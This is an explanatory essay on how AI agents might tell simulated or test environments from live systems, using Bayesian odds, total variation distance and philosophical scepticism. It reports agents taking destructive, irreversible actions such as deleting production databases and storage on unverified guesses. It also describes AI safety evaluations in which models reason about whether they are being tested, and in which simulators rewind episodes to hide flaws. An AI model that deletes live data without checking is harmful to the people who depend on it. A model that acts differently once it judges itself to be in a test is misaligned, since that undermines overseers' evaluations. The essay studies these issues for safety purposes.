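# How an artificial agent could tell a simulation from the real world, and a faithful representation from a distorted one

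## Three questions an agent can ask about what it perceives

An artificial agent, such as a language model that operates a computer or a program that steers a robot, knows its surroundings only through inputs such as text, files, camera frames or sensor readings. These inputs can mislead it. They may come from a simulation, which is an environment that responds as another system would but without that system's effects. They may also include a map or description that does not match what it represents. Even when its inputs are real and accurate, an agent can be wrong about what its own actions will do.

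People face the same difficulties, and philosophers have long argued over whether anyone could know that they are not in a simulation. For AI systems, the question has become practical. Developers now let agents change live websites and databases, and they test the same agents in imitations of those systems, so an agent that mistakes one for the other can do real damage.

### Agents, environments and tool calls

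An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, according to a standard textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats. The environment is whatever produces the agent's inputs and responds to its actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, emphasizes the loop between agent and environment, in which the agent observes, updates its record of the situation, chooses an action and takes the outcome into account when it chooses again. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, and neither is a script that repeats the same steps whatever happens.

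The agent's observations nearly always leave something out. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) writes this as O = Φ(S), where S is the full state of the environment, O is what the agent observes, and Φ is the process that turns S into O. Two different states can produce the same O. When that happens, the agent needs another observation to tell them apart, because studying the first one more closely will not help.

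A language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the format for each request. The model writes a request, a separate program carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. The model "never runs anything on its own", and it never receives the code behind a developer's tool. If it requests the number of rows in a customer table and gets back 41,208, that figure could have come from a live database, a copy of the database, or a one-line script that always prints 41,208.

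Many models also write out their reasoning before they call a tool or give an answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is often their best evidence of what a model took its situation to be. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, searched this text for signs that models had considered whether their actions would hurt real people, and in many runs found none. The text can also be missing for technical reasons. For example, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a Claude model writes none before a tool call if the developer's settings force it to use a tool.

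### The practice database

Suppose that a company asks an agent to delete old customer records. The instructions state that the agent is working in a practice copy of the company's database, where staff try out changes before making them for real. They come with a diagram of the tables in the database and the links between them. One of the agent's tools is a delete command. Before using it, the agent could ask:

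- Is this the practice copy, or the live system that customers use?
- Is the diagram of the database accurate?
- Does "delete" do what the agent expects it to do?

Whether an agent is working in a practice copy or the live system depends on where its inputs come from and where its actions go. The question about the diagram is different because a diagram is a representation, meaning it stands for something else, its target. Its fidelity is how closely it matches that target. Fidelity is separate from realism, which is how much the diagram looks like something the real world would produce. The question about the delete command concerns the agent's world model, the part of the agent that predicts what its environment will do. This part need not be a distinct component. An agent that deletes a record and expects to be able to restore it tomorrow has a world model in which deletion is reversible,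 even if that assumption is not written down anywhere.

An agent can get any of these right and the others wrong. It may be in the practice copy with a diagram that somebody drew two years ago and never updated, or in the live system with a perfect diagram. The perfect diagram would not help it notice that the system is live, because the company built the practice copy to have the same tables.

### How the answers have come apart in practice

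In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, was working for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a test version of the software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent met a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a block of cloud storage. The agent was right that it was in staging, but PocketOS's live database depended on the same storage. When later asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though the guess fits what happened.

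The company's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the hosting company, Railway, let a single request erase both the storage and its backups without asking for confirmation. Railway later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The effect of a delete command therefore depends partly on the provider's rules, which can change after an agent has learned them.

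A faulty representation caused damage in February 2026, in a case the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file", which lists the infrastructure it manages. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and copied the old files over. The agent unpacked them, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran the command that destroys everything on the list, which now included the infrastructure of a live teaching platform with two and a half years of students' work.

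*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the accident to a mistake that confused the software about what was "real", but no simulation was involved. The duplicates were as real as the platform, and the command worked as designed. The agent used the old state file as a description of the duplicates. The file was inaccurate for that purpose, though it may have described the teaching platform well. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the database about a day later.

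Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, provided a plainer example of a wrong world model in July 2025. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded. On Windows, the move command renames a file if the destination folder does not exist. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained. The agent was wrong about whether the folder existed and then about what the move commands did, though it was right about where it was working.

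AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes how a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project in July 2026. The agent ran a command that requires the address of a disposable "shadow" database, which the software empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address instead, and the software dropped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian trade-press report, adds that the files for the rebuild were out of date and lacked two of those tables. It is hard to say which error led to the loss. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, or it may have known the database was live but not that the command would empty it.

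### Weighing evidence with odds

When an agent sees something new, its revised estimate should depend on both its earlier estimate and the new evidence. In the invented database example, suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the system is live, perhaps because one in ten of the "practice copies" in its past work turned out to be live. This starting probability is the prior. The agent then sees customer replies arriving in one of the tables and judges that such replies are ten times as likely on a live system as on a practice copy. This factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

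Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two figures. It takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% becomes 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the Odds Rule, the update is a single multiplication:

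odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before the observation

For the database, this gives odds of 10 × 1/9 = 10/9, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%. The agent should now think it slightly more likely than not that it is connected to the live system. It would have good reason to stop and check at a much lower probability, because wrongly deleting live records does far more harm than a short delay.

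Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten does not settle the matter here, because the agent's prior was low. An agent that began at 50% would reach odds of 10 to 1, about 91%, on seeing the same replies, while one that began at 1% would reach only 9%. All three agents could agree completely about how strong the evidence is. Base rates are a natural source for a prior, just as a doctor considers how common a disease is before interpreting a test for it.

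When a reply arrives, its effect on the agent's estimate depends only on the ratio between the probability of a reply on a live system and the probability on a copy. Whether those probabilities are 50% and 5% in a given hour, or 1% and 0.1%, a reply raises the agent's estimate that the system is live from 10% to 53%. If no reply comes, the size of the probabilities matters too. With the higher pair, an hour of silence has a probability of 50% on a live system and 95% on a copy, so the estimate falls from 10% to about 5.5%. With the lower pair, silence is almost certain either way and the estimate hardly moves.

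An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the agent's belief in either. For example, the agent might find that every table matches the diagram, but a practice copy would match just as well. Järviniemi and colleagues found a real model treating this kind of observation as evidence. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often noticed that a software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI. The researchers classed the inference as invalid because a human maintainer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

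An agent can combine several observations by multiplying their ratios if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. Two independent observations with a ratio of ten each would take the agent from 10% to about 92%. A second customer reply would usually add much less than a second independent observation. If somebody had loaded a batch of old correspondence into the practice copy, the replies would arrive together, so after the first reply, a second would be likely under either hypothesis.

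Finding the numbers for this calculation is harder than doing the arithmetic. An agent may have little idea, for example, how often practice copies contain customer replies. Even accurate numbers would not help if the simulation matched the live system in every possible observation, because an observation changes the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

### Simulated worlds and simulated parts

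An environment can combine live and simulated parts, or it can be simulated throughout. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, simulates everything, including the robot, the objects and the camera frames. The models rarely mention this in their reasoning, although the frames do not look like photographs.

Other environments mix real and simulated parts. Tool calls make this easy, because a developer can replace the program behind one tool and leave the rest alone. Järviniemi and colleagues started with the record of a task that a model had carried out on the real internet, edited a summary of it, and let models continue from there. A simulator with no internet access wrote the replies to every later tool call, so the models' history came largely from real events but the new replies did not.

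A realistic task can also be set in an unrealistic environment, or an unrealistic task in a realistic one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore treats a model's task separately from the realism of the user messages and tool replies around it. Whether an agent is being tested is a further question, because a test can use real systems. An agent that correctly recognises a test may still be wrong to conclude that its actions have no effect outside it.

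In the database example, the records might be practice records while the tool that sends email is live, so deleting a fictitious account would send a real customer a notice of closure. The agent would need to estimate separately whether each part its action could reach is live. The customer replies are mainly evidence about whether the mail system is connected to real people. They raise the probability that the database is live only to the extent that live mail systems and live databases tend to go together. If the company often connects its practice copy to real mail, the replies are much weaker evidence about the database.

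## Arguments that no agent could know it is not in a simulation

### What "real" can mean

The records in a practice database are real files on a real disk, even though no customer's account depends on them. Philosophers disagree about whether something similar holds for a whole simulated world. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), David Chalmers defends what he calls simulation realism, the view that if we have spent our lives in a computer simulation, the tables and trees around us are still real and are made of digital information. He argues that physics describes things by their structure and by what they do. On this account, a photon is whatever plays the photon's role in the theory, so if bits in a computer play that role, photons exist and are made of bits.

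The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that our experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as distance, and that nothing inside a computer has those properties. Chalmers answers by comparing space with colour. Apples seem to have a simple, primitive redness on their surface. Science has found no such property, yet apples are red. In the same way, "the tree is ten metres away" could be true in a simulation because some digital relation plays the role of distance.

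Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), grants that simulated objects are real but argues that a simulation can still be an illusion. Schneider imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a world with invented laws of nature, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills it with deceptive AIs. Objects such as tables are real in this world, but its inhabitants are wrong about almost everything else. Schneider contrasts this with climate models and simulations of particle collisions, whose builders aim for accuracy. Assuming that we are probably simulated, Schneider estimates that the chance that our world is a deception may be under 10%, but is too high to dismiss. This estimate relies on extrapolating a long way from misbehaviour in current AI systems to the motives of an alien superintelligence. The argument that a simulation can be an illusion doesn't depend on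 the estimate, because a world could contain real objects and still mislead everyone in it.

An agent whose actions may affect others also needs to know whether they reach anyone who could be harmed. Usually that means people outside the simulation, though it would include simulated people if they were conscious. Chalmers is right that the practice records exist, and perhaps nobody set out to deceive the agent, but the agent can't infer from either fact whether deleting a record will close somebody's account. Chalmers accepts that a simulated world in which other people only appeared to have minds would be a very bad one, even if its objects were real. In what follows, a "live" system is one whose changes reach real people.

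### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. If an agent knows that its system is live, then it knows that the system is not a perfect imitation of a live one.
2. The agent does not know that the system is not a perfect imitation.
3. Therefore, the agent does not know that its system is live.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* traces this form of argument to René Descartes, who asked how anyone could know that they were not dreaming. Modern versions usually replace the dreamer with a brain in a vat, which a supercomputer stimulates just as the world would stimulate an ordinary brain. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

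If simulation realism is right, a simulated table is a real table, so I can know that there is a table in front of me without first ruling out a simulation. An agent could likewise know that a table in its database has 41,208 rows. But simulation realism would not let the agent know that the system is live, because an imitation is by definition not live. Chalmers himself holds that we cannot know we are not in a simulation.

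The argument for the second premise is that a perfect imitation would give the agent the same inputs as the live system, whatever the agent did, so no observation could change the probability that the agent is in one. An agent that initially gives a perfect imitation a one-in-a-million chance should still give it that chance after a year of observation, so the argument does not make an imitation probable. The dispute is over whether an agent can know something when its evidence does nothing to rule out the alternative.

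The first premise rests on the closure principle, according to which anyone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it also knows the second. Fred Dretske rejected this principle in 1970 with the example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra" and seems to know that it is a zebra. The visitor can deduce that the animal is not a mule painted with stripes, but has not checked for paint, and many people hesitate to say that the visitor knows this.

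Dretske explained the difference with what he called conclusive reasons. The book *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* describes a conclusive reason for a belief as one that a person would not have if the belief were false. At a normal zoo, if there had been no zebra in the pen, the visitor would have seen an empty pen or some other animal, so what the visitor sees is a conclusive reason to believe that the animal is a zebra. It is not a conclusive reason to believe that the animal is not a painted mule, because a painted mule would have looked the same.

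An agent might use this reply if practice copies at its company never received customer mail. If the system were not live, the agent would have seen no customer mail, so seeing the mail would let it know that the system is live. It still would not know that the system is not a perfect imitation. The agent would therefore have to accept both "I know this is live" and "for all I know, this is an imitation", which is an odd pair of statements.

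Stine (1976) avoids that result by keeping closure and relaxing what knowledge requires. On Stine's view, the visitor knows the animal is a zebra without any particular evidence that it isn't a painted mule, since nobody at an ordinary zoo has reason to take that possibility seriously. Stine quotes the philosopher D. M. Armstrong's comparison to a thermometer, which can be a good one even if it is reliable only in a certain sort of environment. Dretske's and Stine's replies both work for ordinary zoos, but on either account a glance would not be enough for knowledge at a zoo that regularly painted its mules. AI agents often work in conditions closer to those of the second zoo, because developers routinely build imitations of live systems.

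Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, from 1981, shows the same dependence. Nozick held that someone knows a claim only if they would not have believed it had it been false. An agent facing a perfect imitation of a live system would still believe it was not facing an imitation, so that belief fails the condition. Its belief that the system is live might pass, depending on what the agent would have seen if the system were not live. If it would have seen a crude copy with obviously invented customers, it would have noticed. If it would have seen a close replica, it does not know that its system is live, even if its belief is true.

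Nozick's condition may be too strict. Suppose an agent saves a file with a program that has worked a million times. The agent seems to know that the file is there, yet it would have believed this even if the program had silently failed. Someone who counts this as knowledge cannot use Nozick's condition to defend the second premise.

G. E. Moore reversed the argument by holding up his hands as proof of an external world. An agent reasoning the same way would say that it knows the system is live, and deduce that the system is not an imitation. As it stands, this assumes what the sceptic denies. In Christopher Peacocke's more careful version, seeing an object is itself evidence, and a simulated being would not have that evidence.

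Chalmers replies with a series of cases. In one, a reliable authority reports that half of all people have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate normal-looking surroundings. Someone who then sees a cat should be only 50% confident that it is there, even if the cat is real. In another, nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms. A visitor looking at a real one should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram. Chalmers notes that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio would allow that the visitor might still know the zebra is real, but even on that view the visitor would be unreasonable to believe it.

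These cases weaken Moore's reply only when there is good reason to think that imitations are common. Chalmers accepts this, and for human beings he takes that reason from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument.

### Putnam's brain in a vat

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true if the thinker has always been one. His argument relies on externalism about meaning, the view that what a person's words refer to depends partly on the person's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates externalism with Putnam's story of Oscar, who lives on Earth, and Toscar, who lives on a planet where the lakes and taps contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. The two are internally alike and neither knows any chemistry, but Oscar's word "water" refers to water and Toscar's refers to the other liquid.

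A brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat has never encountered a real vat, so its word "vat" refers to the vats in its simulated world. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it means that it is a brain in one of those simulated vats. That is false, because in its simulated world it has a body and walks around. The thought is also false for anyone who is not a brain in a vat. Since the thought is false whoever thinks it, each of us can apparently conclude that we are not lifelong brains in vats.

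According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what the argument proves. One worry is that it changes what the brain can say but not the brain's predicament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes it as an apparent refutation of one version of the vat hypothesis, but it does not refute other versions.

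Suppose a woman grows up in the ordinary world and learns the word "vat" from real vats. One night a surgeon removes her brain, puts it in a vat and connects it to a computer, which philosophers call recent envatment. When she wonders the next morning whether she is a brain in a vat, her word still refers to real vats, so the answer is yes. Putnam's argument does not apply to her, because it works only for a mind whose words got their meaning inside the simulation.

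A language model being tested is in a position much like hers. It learned words such as "customer" and "server" from text by people who had dealt with customers and servers. Many externalists hold that reference can pass from one speaker to the next, which is how people today can talk about Aristotle. If a model's words refer to anything, they probably do so through such a chain. When a developer connects the model to a simulated database, its word "customer" still refers to real customers, while "this database" refers to whatever database it is using. The statement "this database holds the accounts of real customers" is then meaningful and false.

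Whether a model's words refer to anything is disputed. If they don't, Putnam's argument is no use to the model either, since it requires the words to refer to simulated things. A long enough stay in a simulation might also change what a mind's words refer to, as many externalists believe would happen to somebody who moved permanently to Toscar's planet. A test that lasts a few hours is unlikely to do that. The hardest case is a model that did much of its training in simulated environments as well as on human text, because it would have learned its words from both.

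### Bostrom's simulation argument

A sceptic needs only the possibility of a simulation, but Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, addressed how probable it is. He assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and estimated what an advanced civilisation could compute. Simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take very roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate that history in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power. Simulating the surroundings would take little extra computation, because the simulators could leave out anything that nobody was looking at.

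Call such a run an ancestor simulation. Let P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this advanced stage, I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then:

simulated fraction = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred reaches the stage, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. Then P × I × N is 10, and the simulated fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. With a billion simulations each, the fraction is 99.99%. Since Bostrom expects N to be enormous, he concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation reaches the stage, almost none of those that reach it are interested, or almost everyone with experiences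 like ours is simulated.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identified a mistake in the formula that had gone unnoticed for years. The formula gives the wrong simulated fraction when civilisations differ in size. Suppose one civilisation has 1,000 members and dies out, while another has 10 members and then runs a single simulation of its history. The formula gives a simulated fraction of one third, but only 10 of the 1,020 people are simulated, or about 1%.

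Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs to the simulation argument. The first adds the assumption that, before the advanced stage, civilisations that never run many simulations are not astronomically larger than those that do. They could still be up to a million times larger. The second compares only people at the same point in history, such as those born a certain number of births away from the invention of the first fast computer processor. Either repair rescues the conclusion with little change to the argument.

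Bostrom gets from this fraction to what a person should believe by using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If you know that 30% of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it. He adds that if everybody in a mostly simulated population bet according to this principle, almost everybody would win.

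In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom says there is a "substantial probability" that we are simulated, but he does not conclude that we are, and he declines to name a figure. He says that, unlike the traditional sceptic, he starts from what we believe about computers and the future and asks what else we should believe as a result.

### Objections to the simulation argument

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that there will be large numbers of simulated minds like ours, because he does not see why anyone would want them. He argues that a research project would hardly need a complete world, and that creating one for recreation would be rather sadistic. Advanced beings might have motives we cannot guess, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that appealing to such motives removes much of the simulation argument's force, which was supposed to come from our own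 picture of the world.

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that software could have experiences like ours. Brains combine the firing of individual neurons with slower electrical rhythms that spread across large regions, and the exact timing of each affects the other. A program can calculate what those rhythms would do without containing anything like them. If experience depends on such physical details, simulated minds would need special hardware and be too expensive to make in large numbers. This view depends on unsettled science, as he acknowledges, and so does Bostrom's assumption that software could have such experiences.

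Other critics attack the indifference principle. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argues that specific information about yourself should override general proportions. Someone who knows that few people like spaghetti westerns can still reasonably be confident that she likes them. Bostrom restricts his principle to people who have no such information, so whether it applies to us depends on what information we have.

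An agent's private knowledge does not seem enough to show that it is not simulated. Suppose a woman believes that her descendants will simulate her century, but that nobody will ever recover the contents of a diary she burned. She therefore believes that no simulated person has read the diary, and because she has read it, she concludes that she is not simulated. A simulated woman with an equally private diary could reason the same way and be wrong. Before anyone has seen the diary, it seems no more likely to appear in the original century than in any one of the simulations.

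That answer is plausible, but it changes the argument. To learn that she may be simulated, the woman now has to consider other possible worlds, in which her diary belongs to one of the simulations, and decide how likely each was to begin with. She can no longer just count the people in the world she already believes in. Bostrom's principle provides no method for this, and the task gets harder as the worlds become less alike.

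*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2021) presents a newer argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsimulated civilisation like ours has a 1% chance of running a million simulations. Then for every 100 units of confidence that we are unsimulated, one belongs to the case in which we go on to run them. The indifference principle requires a million units of confidence that we are inside such a simulation for that one unit, so the odds are 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated. A reader who finds this hard to believe can lower the 1% instead. Accepting the indifference principle is itself a reason to doubt that unsimulated people will ever run so many simulations.

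In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) questions whether there is any correct probability to assign. Adlam separates two kinds of uncertainty about one's place in the world. Somebody who wakes without a clock is unsure of the time, but physical processes in the body determined when they woke, and their estimate should reflect those processes. The second kind arises if a machine destroys a woman and makes two exact copies, then dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before either looks in a mirror, each can wonder which copy she is. All the physical facts are settled, and no process placed "her" in one body rather than the other. Adlam argues that reason does not require her to assign any particular probability, not even 50%.

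If we are unsure which of many identical minds we are, some simulated and some not, then our uncertainty is like that of the two copies, and either high or low confidence in being simulated would be permissible. Bostrom's point about betting does not persuade Adlam, who thinks the right bet in such cases depends on what the bettor wants to achieve. On this view, someone who knew that 999 of 1,000 identical copies were simulated could be confident of being the exception without making any error of reasoning, which most people would find hard to accept.

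Finally, the argument may undermine its own evidence. If we are simulated, what we know about computers may be true only of the simulated world. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, one of his three options is true, and if we are not, our evidence is sound and the argument holds. This defends his claim that at least one option is true, but it does not make the third more likely than the others. Godfrey-Smith extends the worry to memory. Simulators who can invent a world can also invent our past, including the last few seconds of our reasoning, so someone who takes that seriously has nothing left to reason from.

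### Why the odds are different for an AI agent

Much of this uncertainty disappears when the agent is an AI system. A language model is already a program, so its developer can run the same model on a live system or an imitation of one without settling whether software can be conscious. The motive for using an imitation is also known, since developers want to see what a model does before it can cause damage.

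They could also count them. An episode is one run of an agent, from its instructions to its last action. Suppose a developer's logs for one month show 100,000 episodes in which an agent had a tool for deleting records, and 90,000 of these were tests. For an episode drawn at random from these, the probability that the system was live is 10%, the same as the agent's prior in the earlier database example. The proportion is also the same as in Chalmers's zoo, where nine out of ten zebras are holograms, but here it comes from an actual count.

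Adlam's objection mostly does not apply, because a physical process determines whether each episode is a test or real use. An engineer starts a test, or a customer sends a request, and the agent's estimate should reflect how often each happens. Weatherson's point still matters, because that frequency can depend on what the agent sees. Tests might make up 90% of all episodes with a delete tool but only 20% of those that begin with months of correspondence from a particular company. An agent that can see such correspondence should use the 20% figure.

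But the agent does not normally have the logs. It may have only a rough idea of the proportions from its training or from what its developer has told it, and the developer can change them at any time by running more tests. So although the prior has a correct value, the agent may get it badly wrong.

The reply to Adlam does not apply to exact replays. Suppose a developer saves the opening of one real episode and runs it another 99 times with simulated tools. All 100 runs have the same input until the first tool result arrives, so until then the model is in much the same position as the woman's copies. The UK AI Security Institute came fairly close to this when it tested Mythos 5 by continuing edited records of real internet tasks in a simulator.

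We can still work out what the model should do without deciding how confident it should be. If it deletes records whenever it receives that input, one of the 100 runs destroys real data. If it always checks first, the data survives and the other 99 runs take slightly longer. This comparison covers all the runs together, so it doesn't require knowing which run the model is in.

### Doubting the world and doubting a test environment

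An agent may be able to tell a practice copy of a database from the live one even if nobody can refute the idea that the whole universe is a simulation. Both databases would be inside the simulated universe, and only deleting records from the live one would close people's accounts. Customer replies would still be evidence that a database is live, unless the agent had some reason to think that the universe's simulators were interfering with that particular database.

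The sceptical argument also depends on the imitation being perfect. Teams build test environments to deadlines and usually cover only what they expect an agent to look at. Some possible observation will probably distinguish a test environment from the live system, although the agent may lack the tools, time or permission to make it. The second premise may therefore be false for a particular test environment.

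Developers share one advantage with Bostrom's imagined simulators, who could undo any mistake by rewinding the simulation a few seconds and running it again. A developer can stop an episode, correct a faulty tool result and restart the model from an earlier point with no memory of the fault, but only if the developer notices the fault.

An agent that is about to delete customer records therefore needs to find out whether the live system uses the same storage, as it did at PocketOS, not whether the universe is a simulation. The hosting provider's records could show this.

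## What evidence can separate a simulation from the real world

### Measuring how far two environments differ

An agent's chance of telling a simulation from the real system depends on how differently the two respond. Suppose the agent sends one query to a database and must guess from the reply whether the database is real or simulated. If every possible reply is as likely from a simulated database as from a real one, the reply doesn't help the agent guess. If the two have no possible replies in common, one reply is enough to tell which it is.

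Statisticians measure the cases in between with the total variation distance, or TV. For each possible reply, take the gap between its probability in the simulation and its probability in the real system, then add up the gaps and halve the total:

TV = ½ × the sum of |probability in the simulation − probability in reality|

The total variation distance (TV) between two systems is 0 when they behave identically and 1 when they have no reply in common. If the agent starts out thinking the two systems are equally likely, the best possible test on one observation is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

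Suppose 30% of replies are very fast in the simulation, perhaps because it has fewer records to search, and 10% are in the real system. The gap is 20 percentage points for fast replies and 20 for all others, so TV is 0.2, and the best test based on the speed of one reply is right 60% of the time. In this test, the agent guesses "simulation" after a fast reply and "real" after any other. Out of 100 simulated and 100 real cases, it gets 30 of the simulated cases and 90 of the real ones right, or 120 of 200.

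More replies help. Each fast reply multiplies the odds of a simulation by 3, which is 30% divided by 10%. Each of the others multiplies them by 7/9. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios, and the unit for natural logarithms is the nat. A fast reply adds 1.10 nats in favour of a simulation, and any other reply takes away 0.25. If the agent really is in the simulation, the average gain per reply is

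0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 nats

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so an agent starting from even odds needs about 30 replies to reach them. If the system is real, the evidence builds up more slowly, at about 0.12 nats per reply, so the agent needs about 40.

These are averages, and the odds an agent reaches depend heavily on luck. An agent in the simulation that sees nine fast replies out of 30 reaches odds of 100 to 1. With six it reaches less than 2 to 1, and with twelve more than 5,000 to 1. The calculation assumes that replies are independent, so it would fail if the whole network were fast one morning.

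### Choosing what to observe

An agent can also choose actions to which a simulation and the real world would respond differently. The visitor to Dretske's zoo couldn't tell by looking whether the striped animal was a zebra or a well-painted mule, but rubbing the stripes with a wet cloth would probably settle it. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether a database is real could ask the engineer who runs it. The answer may be more informative than hundreds of timing measurements, but only if it reaches the agent by a route that a simulator doesn't control.

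The most informative action may be one the agent should not take. For example, deleting a customer's account and waiting for a complaint would be a very good way to tell a live system from a practice copy, but if the system were live, it would do the harm the agent was trying to avoid.

Other differences never show up in the agent's inputs. If a mail tool returns "sent" whether or not it delivers the message, the agent can send a thousand messages without learning whether anyone receives them. Two environments are indistinguishable to an agent if every strategy it could follow would give it the same probabilities of seeing the same things in both, even if the environments differ greatly for the people outside.

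### Why a flaw is stronger evidence than the lack of one

Suppose a certain flaw, such as a record whose contents change every time someone reads it, never occurs in real systems. One clear case of that flaw would prove that a system is simulated. Finding no flaw wouldn't prove that the system is real, because a good simulation might not show one either.

Finding no flaw is still some evidence that the system is real. Let q be the probability that a simulation would have shown the agent a flaw by now. Seeing none multiplies the agent's odds that the system is real by 1/(1 − q). When q is one half, the odds double. As the agent keeps looking, q rises, but it can't exceed the share of simulations that contain a flaw this agent could find. If one simulation in 20 has no such flaw, the factor never exceeds 20. An agent that began with a 10% probability that its system was real could then reach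 69% at most, however long it searched.

Developers can also rewind an episode to hide a flaw that the agent has noticed. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. A second language model wrote the reply to every command and sometimes rewound the episode after GPT-6 Astra noticed one of its mistakes. A model in that position would overestimate q if it considered only how often simulators make mistakes.

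An agent can also mistake evidence against a simulation for evidence of one. Järviniemi and colleagues quote a response in which Mythos 5 noted that separate sources agreed on the date and called this "the signature of a high-fidelity emulated/proxied external world". They classed the argument as invalid because a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. If disagreement between the sources would have made a simulation more likely, agreement must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

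In other responses, Mythos 5 took the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was first deployed in June 2026. An agent can mistake an error in its own beliefs about the world for a flaw in the environment.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

The TV formula allows the agent any test, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers use a more practical notion. They call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a measure of size such as the length of a secret key. For every efficient test, the gap between the probability that it outputs "simulation" on data from one source and the probability that it does so on data from the other must shrink faster than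 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power as n grows. TV is the largest gap that any test could achieve with unlimited time.

The two measures can disagree almost completely. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. With a 128-bit seed, it can produce at most 2^128 different strings. If each string is a million bits long, that is a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the TV between the generator's output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. But the obvious way to detect this difference is to try every seed, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. Cryptographers have looked for a shortcut in the best generators and not found one, though nobody has proved that none exists. A simulator can therefore produce false sensor noise that the agent has no practical way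 to tell from real noise.

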